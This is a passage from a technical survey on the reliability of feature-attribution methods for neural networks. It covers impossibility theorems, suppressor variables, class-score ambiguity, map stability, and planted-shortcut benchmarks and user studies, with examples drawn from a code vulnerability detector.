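For the detector that needs both the array and `strcpy`, people could predict the effect of removing several tokens by adding up their scores. If the family of removals contains only single removals, scores of 1 and 1 are exact. If it contains only the removal of both tokens, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 are exact, while 1 and 1 would predict a drop of 2 when the real drop is 1. If it contains all three removals, no pair of scores is exact, and the best choice is 2/3 for each token, which is wrong by 1/3 every time. Deletion and Integrated Gradients give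 this detector different scores, and each is faithful to a different family, so which one is faithful depends on the family.

The validity condition settles the off-distribution objection in principle by excluding interventions that the model never trained for. In practice, this disqualifies most removal tests on existing classifiers. Madsen and colleagues' own language model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in masked tokens, so masked inputs are within its training distribution. They developed the definition and the model together. A detector trained in the usual way would need further training on inputs with gaps before the same test could apply.

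Redundancy remains a problem even when a model has been trained on masked inputs. Such a model may predict from `buf` and `name` that the missing word is `strcpy`, and its output might then barely change. The score for `strcpy` would be close to 0, which correctly measures the effect of hiding that one word, but the output may still depend on whether the function copies a string.

The definition also limits what a successful test can show. If the family consists of removals, the scores predict what happens when parts of `save_name` are removed. Adding the length check is a different intervention, so a map could predict the effect of every removal and still not indicate whether the detector would classify the copy as safe once the check was added.

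## What attribution scores can and cannot prove mathematically

People often use attributions to predict how a network would respond to an untried input. If a bank's network refuses a loan and the applicant's income has a positive score, the applicant may expect a higher income to help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such predictions can be no better than guesses unless the user knows something more about the network. Their theorem covers Integrated Gradients, SHAP and every other attribution method with the same two properties.

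### Equal scores and opposite slopes

The single-input networks $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both output 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 gives the input $x = 1$ a score of 1 in both. Any complete explainer with that baseline must give the same score, because its scores must sum to the change in output and there is only one input to score.

At $x = 1$, however, the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $g$ is $3 - 4 = -1$. Raising $x$ to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.88. The function $g$ peaks at $x = 0.75$ and then falls, but the score measures only the net rise from the baseline to $x = 1$.

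A score of 0 can mislead in the same way. The function $x^2 - x$ is 0 at both the baseline, $x = 0$, and the input, $x = 1$, so $x$ gets a score of 0, although the slope at the input is 1. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result, but the values alone are not enough to show this.

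Networks can also behave identically near the input and get different scores. Let $h(x) = x$ for $x \ge 0.5$ and $h(x) = 5x - 2$ below that. Around $x = 1$, $h$ and $f$ are identical, but $h(0) = -2$, so the score for $h$ is 3.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem extends this example to networks with many inputs. It has three premises:

- The explainer is complete and linear. For SHAP, whose baseline is a whole set of examples, completeness means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over that set. Linearity here means that if a network is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.
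- The class of possible networks is rich enough. Whatever the output does near the input, the class must contain networks that continue from there in straight pieces to any chosen value. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.
- The question is how the output changes when one input entry moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside that range.

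The theorem holds because, for any behaviour near the input and any score $s$, we can construct a function of entry $j$ alone that follows that behaviour within $\delta$ of the input, then runs in a straight line to a baseline value $s$ lower than the output at the input. Linearity gives the other entries a score of 0, and completeness gives entry $j$ a score of exactly $s$. The same attribution therefore fits both a network whose output rises with entry $j$ near the input and one whose output falls.

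Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test. Suppose someone has a rule for turning an attribution into a verdict of "rising" or "falling". Let Spec be the lowest probability of a correct verdict among all the rising networks, and Sens the lowest among all the falling ones. Then

$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}.$$

If a rising and a falling network have the same attribution, any rule based on that attribution gives the verdict "rising" equally often for both. The rule's rates of correct verdicts for the two networks therefore add up to 1, so no rule can do better on both than a coin flip, which achieves 0.5 for each.

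The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the scores are misleading for networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues give an average-case result for a very simple family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, they put the chance that the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25 and 50 per cent, provided the average of $x^n$ over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1. For example, if $n = 2$ and the baseline is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, the score is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, so their signs differ about 31 per cent of the time.

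That range holds if the baseline values also average 0, but the stated condition alone does not guarantee it. For example, a single baseline of 0.8 meets the stated condition, but the score becomes $0.36a - 0.2$, and the signs differ only about 2 per cent of the time. A baseline close to the input makes the score behave more like a slope, but black images and rows of padding are usually far from it.

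They also tested trained networks on five tables of data, such as credit applications, and three image collections. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. But the image tests changed single pixels, while people read heat maps by region, so these results are weaker evidence about whether a highlighted region matters.

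### What the theorem means for tokens

The proof assumes inputs that can vary continuously, which tokens can't, but Bilodeau and colleagues say that the argument also works for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. For example, suppose a detector reads one token, which may be padding, `strcpy` or `strncpy`, a C function that copies at most a stated number of characters. Detector A outputs 0, 1 and 1 for these tokens, respectively, and detector B outputs 0, 1 and 0. With padding as the baseline, every complete explainer gives `strcpy` an attribution score of 1 in both detectors. A programmer therefore can't tell from the map whether switching from `strcpy` to `strncpy` will clear the warning.

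If each token can only be present or absent, the difficulty comes from combinations. Integrated Gradients, for example, gave the same scores to the detector that flags either of two calls and the one that needs both. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, trained networks on small logical datasets and found that no explainer they tested captured all the necessary information in every scenario. They recommend adding scores for pairs of inputs. One simple pair score is

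$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0),$$

which is −1 when either call is enough and +1 when the detector needs both. Pair scores separate these two rules, but a function of 500 tokens has 124,750 pairs, which is far too many to show as colours on a page.

### Limits on curvature

One reply to the theorem is to rule out networks like $g$. If the network is a weighted sum, changing an entry by a given amount has the same effect at every input, and all of these explainers describe the network correctly. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any smooth enough network, there is some range around the input within which the gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to an entry. But they can't say in advance how small that range is, and the gradient can be wrong about larger changes.

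Between these two cases, what matters is how sharply the function bends. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider any explainer that is complete and linear, gives 0 to inputs the function ignores, and changes its scores only slightly when the function changes slightly. For a smooth function, its scores must equal

$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + r, \qquad \|r\| \le \frac{L_x\, d\, M}{2},$$

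where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, $d$ is the number of inputs, $M$ is the largest curvature of $f$, and $L_x$ limits how fast the scores can change with the function. With a baseline of zeros, the main term is gradient times input.

For $f(x) = x$ the curvature is 0, so the score is exactly the slope times the distance. For $g$ the curvature is 4, and the score of 1 is the sum of a main term of −1 and a remainder of 2. With a single input at distance 1 from the baseline, the remainder is at most $M/2$ if the curvature is at most $M$. If the curvature is known to be at most 4, a score above 2 therefore proves that the slope is positive, but a score of 1 doesn't determine its sign.

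This gets around the theorem, but it is hard to apply to a real detector. A 510-token function enters the network as several hundred numbers per token, so $d$ is above 100,000. ReLU networks also have sharp corners, where the curvature is not finite. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing the corners, but the curvature grows without limit as the smoothing becomes finer, and the bound grows with it.

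They conclude that the axioms are too strict, rather than proposing to restrict networks, and they keep only linearity. They choose an attribution for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then build up all other functions by addition. One version of their method scores an entry by fixing its value and averaging the output over all values of the other entries. This version drops completeness but doesn't solve the problem of slopes. With a single input there is nothing to average over, so the score is just the output, which is 1 for both $f$ and $g$ at $x = 1$.

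### Running the network on the changed input

Bilodeau and colleagues prefer to answer the question directly. To find out how the network responds to a change, make the change and run the network. For the question whether an entry matters at all within a range $\delta$, they pick $n$ random values in the range and report that the entry matters if the output changes. Suppose the output can never change more than $L$ times as fast as the input. An entry the network ignores never causes a false alarm, and the test detects a change of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

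$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five runs detect the effect 92 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of entries that may have to change together. For ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs to detect the effect more than 90 per cent of the time.

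Running the detector directly works well for specific questions about programs. To learn whether a detector responds to the length check in `save_name`, someone can run it on the function with and without the check, which takes two runs and no explainer. But this works only if they already suspect that the length check matters. No one can try every possible edit to a function, so a heat map may still help people choose which edits to try, even if it can't predict the results.

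### An input that is unrelated to the label

A score can be right about the network and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse an example from a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues. The label $z$ is 1 or −1. One input contains the label and some noise, and the other contains only the noise:

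$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

The best classifier computes $x_1 - x_2 = z$ and is always right. By itself, $x_2$ has no statistical relation to the label, because the noise is the same for both classes, but it improves the prediction by cancelling the noise in $x_1$. An input like this is called a suppressor variable. The twelve "uninformative" entries in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data were also suppressor variables.

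| Label $z$ | Noise $\eta$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 and −3 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 and −3 |

The suppressor gets a score of −3 in both rows, although a value of 3 is equally common in both classes. A reader would naturally mistake the negative score for evidence against class 1.

Suppressors can outrank informative inputs. In a more general version of the example, the informative input and the suppressor have noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and their best weights are in the ratio $1 : -c\,s_1/s_2$. With $s_1 = 3$, $s_2 = 1$ and $c = 0.8$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude as the informative input's. Keeping only the top-ranked input would therefore keep the suppressor and discard the only input that carries information about the label.

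Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for many explainers. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all attribute importance to the suppressor, though Integrated Gradients gives it a score of 0 when $x_2$ equals its baseline value. A removal test would also count $x_2$ as important, because setting it to 0 in the table's top row changes the output from 1 to 4.

The methods that give the suppressor exactly 0 all use statistics of the data as well as the network. One of them scores each input by its covariance with the output, which is $z$ here, and the covariance of $\eta$ with $z$ is 0. But using the data doesn't guarantee a score of 0. A version of SHAP that fills in missing inputs with values typical given the remaining inputs still gives $x_2$ a nonzero score, because $x_2$ becomes informative once $x_1$ is known.

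### Two readings of the suppressor's score

Wilming and colleagues consider the non-zero score an error. They propose that an input can be important only if it has a statistical association with the label, because people usually assume such an association when they hear that a feature is important. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in experiments that many popular explainers do badly by this definition. The worry is reasonable in medicine, where a pathologist may take a highlighted patch of tissue as a sign of disease even though it may only have helped the network correct for uneven staining.

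The other reading is that the score is correct, because the network does use $x_2$ and changing $x_2$ changes the output. If the sensor that measures $x_2$ broke, the classifier would start making mistakes, and a map that gave $x_2$ a score of 0 would have hidden that risk. This reading better describes what the network has learned, which is to subtract the noise using $x_2$. However, it is a mistake to infer that a feature is a sign of the class because the network uses it.

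The same mistake is easy to make with code. Suppose long functions contain more copy calls whether or not they are vulnerable, and vulnerable functions contain more than safe functions of the same length. A good detector would count the calls and subtract an amount for length. A faithful map would then give small negative scores to many ordinary lines, and a programmer might conclude that the detector treats those lines as signs of safe code, when it only uses them to measure length.

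A score also can't distinguish a shortcut from a suppressor. If a map highlights a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, the network may be using it to guess the diagnosis or to correct for differences between hospitals' scanners. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a model may use an attribute merely to remove variation related to it from other inputs. The training data can help tell the two apart, because a shortcut is correlated with the label and a pure suppressor isn't. A real input may act partly as both, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed correct score for such mixtures. Their proofs cover only a linear classifier with two inputs.

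### Class scores that the probabilities do not determine

Srinivas and Fleuret found a serious problem with explaining class scores from before the softmax, as most methods do. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add the same function $q(x)$ to every class score. The probabilities stay the same for every input, because the extra factor cancels:

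$$\frac{e^{S_c + q}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + q}} = \frac{e^{q}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{q}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c.$$

But the gradient of each class score changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla q$. Since $q$ can be any function, the map can look like anything.

For example, let $x_1$ mark the presence of `strcpy` and $x_2$ the presence of a harmless comment. A detector scores "vulnerable" as $S_v = 2x_1$ and "not vulnerable" as $S_n = 0$. A second detector adds $5x_2$ to both scores. For a function that contains both tokens, the results are:

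| | Original detector | With $5x_2$ added to both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "vulnerable" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of $S_v$ | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| Gradient of $S_v - S_n$ | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gradient of $\log P_v$ | (0.24, 0) | (0.24, 0) |

The two detectors always agree, and neither one's decision depends on the comment. Yet a map of $S_v$ for the second detector puts the deepest colour on the comment. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) has the same problem, since it assigns the two tokens scores of 2 and 5. Its guarantee that networks with equal outputs get equal maps applies only to the output the user chose to explain, which here is $S_v$, not the probability.

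Gradients escape the problem if they come from a quantity in which $q$ cancels. Subtracting the other class's score, or the average over all classes, therefore works here too. So does using the probability, its logarithm or the training loss. For the logarithm,

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k,$$

and because the probabilities add up to 1, $\nabla q$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With two classes, the gradients of all these quantities are multiples of one another, so they rank the tokens identically. A detector with only one output score, which it converts directly into a probability, has no second score to shift and avoids the problem altogether.

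Nobody deliberately adds $q$ in ordinary training, but the usual training loss does nothing to keep $q$ small, because it depends only on the probabilities. Gradients of the loss aren't completely safe either. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapid ripple $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$ changes the loss by at most $\varepsilon$ but can change its slope by $m\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the slope can change by 10 while the loss barely changes. When the network is very confident, the true slope of the loss is close to 0, so small disturbances can swamp it.

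### Why the maps still look sensible

Maps of real networks often highlight the right object, even though class-score gradients can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because the class scores also contain a rough model of what the data look like. If $e^{S_c}$ is proportional to the probability of seeing image $x$ among images of class $c$, then $\nabla S_c$ shows which changes would make the image more typical of class $c$. A map for "cat" would then highlight the features that make a picture look like a cat, including features that don't affect the choice between "cat" and "dog".

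They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network normally and three with an added penalty. One penalty brings this hidden model closer to the data, another moves it further away, and the third discourages large gradients. They then replaced the lowest-scored pixels with the average colour and measured accuracy, which should stay high if the maps are good. The maps from the networks with the better hidden model and with small gradients did best, and those from the network with the worse hidden model came last.

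In a further experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret used the maps from all four networks to remove pixels from images given to the normal network. The maps from the network with the better hidden model and from the network with small gradients predicted the normal network's behaviour better than its own maps did. This fits the idea that a map can succeed by showing where the object is, which is useful for any competent network, rather than what this particular network computed. Such a map would be of little use to an auditor looking for a fault in one network.

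Srinivas and Fleuret advise people to avoid class-score gradients if they can. They also recommend measuring removal tests by probability or accuracy, because the change in a class score also depends on $q$. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient and integration methods located the relevant region better when they explained class scores, while methods from the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities. The proof therefore shows what can go wrong, but not how often it happens. Nguyen asks researchers to state exactly which model score an attribution explains, and the comment example shows why that matters even for a classifier with two classes.

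The way inputs are encoded causes a similar ambiguity. Suppose one network receives black as 0 and white as 1, and a second receives them as −1 and 0, with its first layer adjusted to give the same outputs. Gradient times input gives every white pixel a score of 0 in the second network, though not in the first. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps for two such networks. The plain gradient gave the same map for both. So did Integrated Gradients with a black image as its baseline, because the baseline's values change with the encoding.

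*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that people can also exploit these ambiguities by altering a model so that its maps mislead while its predictions stay the same.

### Unstable maps

Even when the question and the class score are fixed, a map may change a great deal for no obvious reason. If it changes between two runs on the same input and network, the explainer is the cause. Many explainers, including LIME and most practical versions of SHAP, rely on random samples. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, treat each score as a distribution over repeated runs and work out how far down the ranking the order remains reliable. For instance, if three tokens average 0.50, 0.31 and 0.30 and each score varies by about 0.02 between runs, the first token reliably ranks highest, but the order of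 the other two is uncertain.

The cause is harder to identify when the map changes because the input did. Consider a one-layer network $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, whose gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$. If the input moves from $x$ to $\tilde x$, the gradient changes by at most

$$\sup_z |H''(z)|\; \|w\|^2\; \|x - \tilde x\|.$$

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses this kind of analysis to show that curvature and the size of the weights control the stability of both gradient maps and Integrated Gradients. At the corner of a ReLU the slope jumps from 0 to 1, so a gradient map that jumps there correctly shows the slope. Training a network to have less curvature should make its maps steadier. It should also make different explainers agree more closely, since curvature limits the remainder in Taimeskhanov and Garreau's formula. But the steadier maps describe the new network, not the one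 that gave unstable maps.

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the network. The usual tests compare maps for inputs that look alike to a person, but a network may treat such inputs very differently. In one example, the network misclassified about half of the copies with random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85 per cent of those with noise of up to 0.06. A faithful map should change if the network's response does. The paper therefore counts two inputs as similar only if the predicted class also gets a similar score, and it trains an image generator to produce such inputs.

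Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained and badly trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. An older measure of stability ranked the explainers differently depending on the network. It placed Integrated Gradients last on a CIFAR-10 network with 83.9 per cent accuracy, but fourth on one with 56.9 per cent. The new measure gave the same ranking for good and bad networks, which they take as a sign that it measures the explainer alone.

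That conclusion is plausible but not proven. A measure that always returned the same ranking would also pass this check. The new measure compares class scores before the softmax, so a function added to all the scores could change which inputs count as similar. Similar outputs can also have different causes. A detector that flags either `strcpy` or `sprintf` gives the same score to code containing only `strcpy` as to code containing only `sprintf`, but a faithful map has to highlight a different token in each case.

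Stability also seems to come with lower fidelity, which Kiourti and colleagues measured as the correlation between the scores of removed parts and the drop in output. In the same experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most stable explainer but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less stable and had higher fidelity. They raise the possibility of a general trade-off but don't claim to have shown one.

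Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that it makes no sense to call a network's explanations stable without naming the explainer. They studied a different kind of change, from further training. Three networks learned to sort chest X-rays into five classes, and Elangovan and Ting compared the maps before and after fine-tuning, which adjusts layers that earlier training had left alone. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The figures show how much the highlighted regions overlapped, with 1 meaning that they were identical:

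| | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are both relatives of Grad-CAM, but the network with the most stable maps depends on which of them is used. For InceptionV3 on images of COVID-19, the overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. A developer who wanted to advertise stable explanations could report only the higher figure.

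The reversal supports Elangovan and Ting's main claim, at least for these two explainers. It doesn't show which explainer is right, because fine-tuning changed the networks themselves. If a network began to rely on a different part of the lung, the map that moved would be the faithful one.

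## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers can check a heat map against the truth if they know what the network relies on, and the surest way to know is to plant a shortcut themselves. For example, they can add a hospital's tag to every X-ray of one class and train a network on the resulting data set. They then add the tag to new images to confirm that it changes the network's classification before checking whether the heat maps highlight it. Unlike blanking out pixels, adding the tag keeps the images close to the training data, which included many tagged images.

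A sensible-looking map proves little when the right answer is unknown. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that people may accept a map only because it highlights what they would have used themselves.

### Confirming the shortcut by behaviour

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure a network's dependence on a planted shortcut with a spurious score. Let $\hat y(x)$ be the class that the network gives to image $x$, and let $x + c$ be the same image with shortcut $c$ added. If the shortcut went with class $j$ in training, the score is

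$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(\hat y(x + c) = j \,\big|\, \hat y(x) \neq j\big).$$

If a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues count a network as relying on a shortcut if the score is above 0.85. They call a network normal if the score is below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut they tested.

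A high score shows that the tag can override the rest of the image, but the network may still use the rest. This uncertainty caused problems for an earlier experiment.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird in a set of photographs on a sky background and every dog on a bamboo forest. They then trained a network with five convolutional layers to tell birds from dogs. When they showed it the backgrounds without animals, it labelled 97 per cent of them as expected, sky as bird and bamboo forest as dog, so the background alone was enough for it to choose a label.

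They computed maps with 15 explainers and compared them with two answer keys using SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity measure. The first key gives all the credit to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen explainers scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on it, but the squared version of SmoothGrad scored 0.063 and VarGrad 0.075. The second key is more lenient because it weights the background by the attribution for a background without an animal. All 15 explainers scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on it, and VarGrad scored highest.

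Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explainers can identify this kind of shortcut. VarGrad's score of 0.98 is weak support for that, since its maps tend to resemble one another. In another of their tests, VarGrad's maps for pictures of clothes had a similarity of 0.92 between two networks, even though one had learned clothes and the other handwritten digits.

A more basic fault of the stricter key is that it may penalize a correct map. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, checked that a network trained on these images can do well with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both. Such a network resembles the detector that accepts either `strcpy` or `sprintf`, so a map that highlights both the bird and the sky may be correct. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*,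 tests only whether a feature gets more credit in a network that depends on it more. Yang found that some explainers are more prone than others to credit features that matter little.

### Making the mark the only clue

Zhou and colleagues close this gap by removing the other clues. With two classes, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and otherwise swap it, then add the planted mark to the images that end up in one class. A network that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, so the bird in the photograph doesn't help predict them, and any network that does well must be using the mark. With 200 test images, the chance of getting at least 190 right by guessing is about $10^{-44}$.

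They also thought about absence. Suppose one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other along the bottom edge. The network may recognise the second class by the lack of a watermark at the top, and a map that highlights the empty top edge would then be right. They therefore count credit anywhere that a mark could have appeared. If $R$ is that region and $s_i$ the score of pixel $i$, the region's share of the credit is

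$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}.$$

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 new photographs of each bird species from Flickr and paired species that a network easily confuses. Each mark was a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change of brightness or hue, confined to part of the image. The researchers trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, and 70 per cent of them exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. Nearly all the credit in these networks' maps should fall inside $R$.

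None of the five explainers (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) did this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of the credit in a region that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have put about 40 per cent there. SHAP therefore found the mark to some extent, but almost a third of its credit went to pixels unconnected with the label.

Some of that stray credit may be deserved. A network can hardly detect that a patch is unusually bright without comparing it with its surroundings, so the surroundings may act as a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the label but improves the prediction. The class score can also vary a little with the bird's feathers without changing the predicted class. High accuracy proves that the network uses the mark, but not that the score depends on the mark alone. This objection is stronger for brightness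 than for a watermark, which a network can recognise by its shape.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) reached a similar result for the plain gradient in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Each of their BlockMNIST images contains two blocks, one with a handwritten digit and one with a pattern that is the same for every class. The pattern doesn't help classify the images, yet the gradients of normally trained networks highlighted it along with the digit. This did not happen in networks with adversarial training, which adds small, deliberately misleading changes to the training images. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of their results, because they tested only normally trained networks.

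### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

The researchers in these experiments knew where to look, but an engineer who receives a finished network usually does not. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study around that situation. They used X-rays of hands, which show a child's stage of growth, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three shortcuts in a single class: a small tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They tested a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50.

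They compared maps from networks that relied on the shortcut with maps from normal networks. These are the SSIM values for the tag on the hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged X-rays: shortcut network and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged X-rays: normal network and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
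| Untagged X-rays: shortcut network and normal network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it (top row), but only slightly less when the network ignores it (the row below). For the dog photographs, the gradient's map resembled the tag more closely in the normal network (0.76) than in the one that relied on the tag (0.71). Someone who saw a bright tag on a single map could not tell whether the network relied on it. Part of the similarity may come from the measure, because a map of the tag alone is mostly blank and so resembles any other mostly blank map.

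Blurring was harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it. On the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to the correct answer was between 0.13 and 0.21. A blurred background has no outline for a map to highlight, and a person who sees colour in the background has no reason to suspect blur.

Adebayo and colleagues intend the bottom row to represent the situation of an engineer who has only untagged images. If the two networks' maps look alike on such images, the engineer cannot tell from them that anything is wrong. Guided backpropagation clearly fails by that standard. The other explainers' maps did differ between the networks, since their similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39 count as weak on the paper's scale. That difference would still be of little use to the engineer, who has one network and no normal copy to compare it with. Even two normal networks might have different maps because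 their training started from different random weights.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this general conclusion, arguing that some explainers may be effective even for unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare very different explainers on this task. A measurable difference between maps would show that they contain a clue, but an engineer would still have to recognise it.

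A map also can't highlight a cue that isn't in the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep and trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. On test photographs without the square, the network often classified sheep as cows. The Grad-CAM map they show for one of these mistakes highlights the sheep. An engineer would conclude that the network had used the right part of the image but misclassified the animal, when the missing square was the real problem.

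Bacha and George therefore compared two gradients for each training image. One shows how the network's weights would have to change to do better on that image, and the other shows the same for the test image. If the two point in similar directions, learning from the training image helps with the test image. They then computed which pixels of the most influential training image produced this similarity, and the red square stood out. The method has an advantage over a map of the test image, although anyone who had looked through a few training photographs of sheep would also have noticed the square. It would be more useful for finding a mark that appears in a small fraction of a large training set.

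### What people do with the maps

A map that reveals a shortcut helps only if people act on what they see. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the network's answers and maps from one of three attribution methods, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for a network that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both networks.

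Most participants noticed that the maps for the background network did not highlight what they had expected, but some still recommended the network. They were much firmer in rejecting networks with faults that led to wrong answers, such as a reset top layer, and they cited the wrong answers, rather than the maps, as their reason. Adebayo and colleagues point out that most people can recognise a dog for themselves. In a field where users can't judge the answers, they might rely more on the maps.

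The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues told one group that the network might rely on a shortcut and did not warn the other. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. A control group saw only the network's answers. These are the median ratings:

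| | No warning, normal network | No warning, shortcut network | Warning, normal network | Warning, shortcut network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who were not warned about a possible shortcut, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut network a median rating of 3, and those who saw only its answers gave it a 4. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the network. The SmoothGrad medians were the same with a warning, so the warning does not seem to have helped people learn more from the maps. Only TCAV led people to reject the network, and it requires the user to have already thought of the tag and collected images of it.

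Fel reached a similar conclusion about other explainers and tasks in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024). Heat maps were enough for real users to spot biases in simple cases but did little to help them understand a model in complex ones.

### Planted words and irrelevant instructions

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied this design to text in *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* They inserted chosen words into sentences so that the words determined the label, then checked whether explainers ranked those words highest. Some shortcuts were single words, while others depended on two words occurring together or on which of the two came first. The last two kinds are closer to code, where a copy is dangerous only in combination with a small array and no length check. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary of the results, how well an explainer did depended on the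 task, the shortcut and other properties of the data. An explainer that does well on film reviews may therefore not do well on a vulnerability detector.

In an experiment on code, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reversed the design by planting irrelevant material. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* introduced their method, FeatureSHAP, which is based on the Shapley value and explains text-generating models rather than classifiers. The two tasks were writing code from a description and summarising a piece of code in a sentence.

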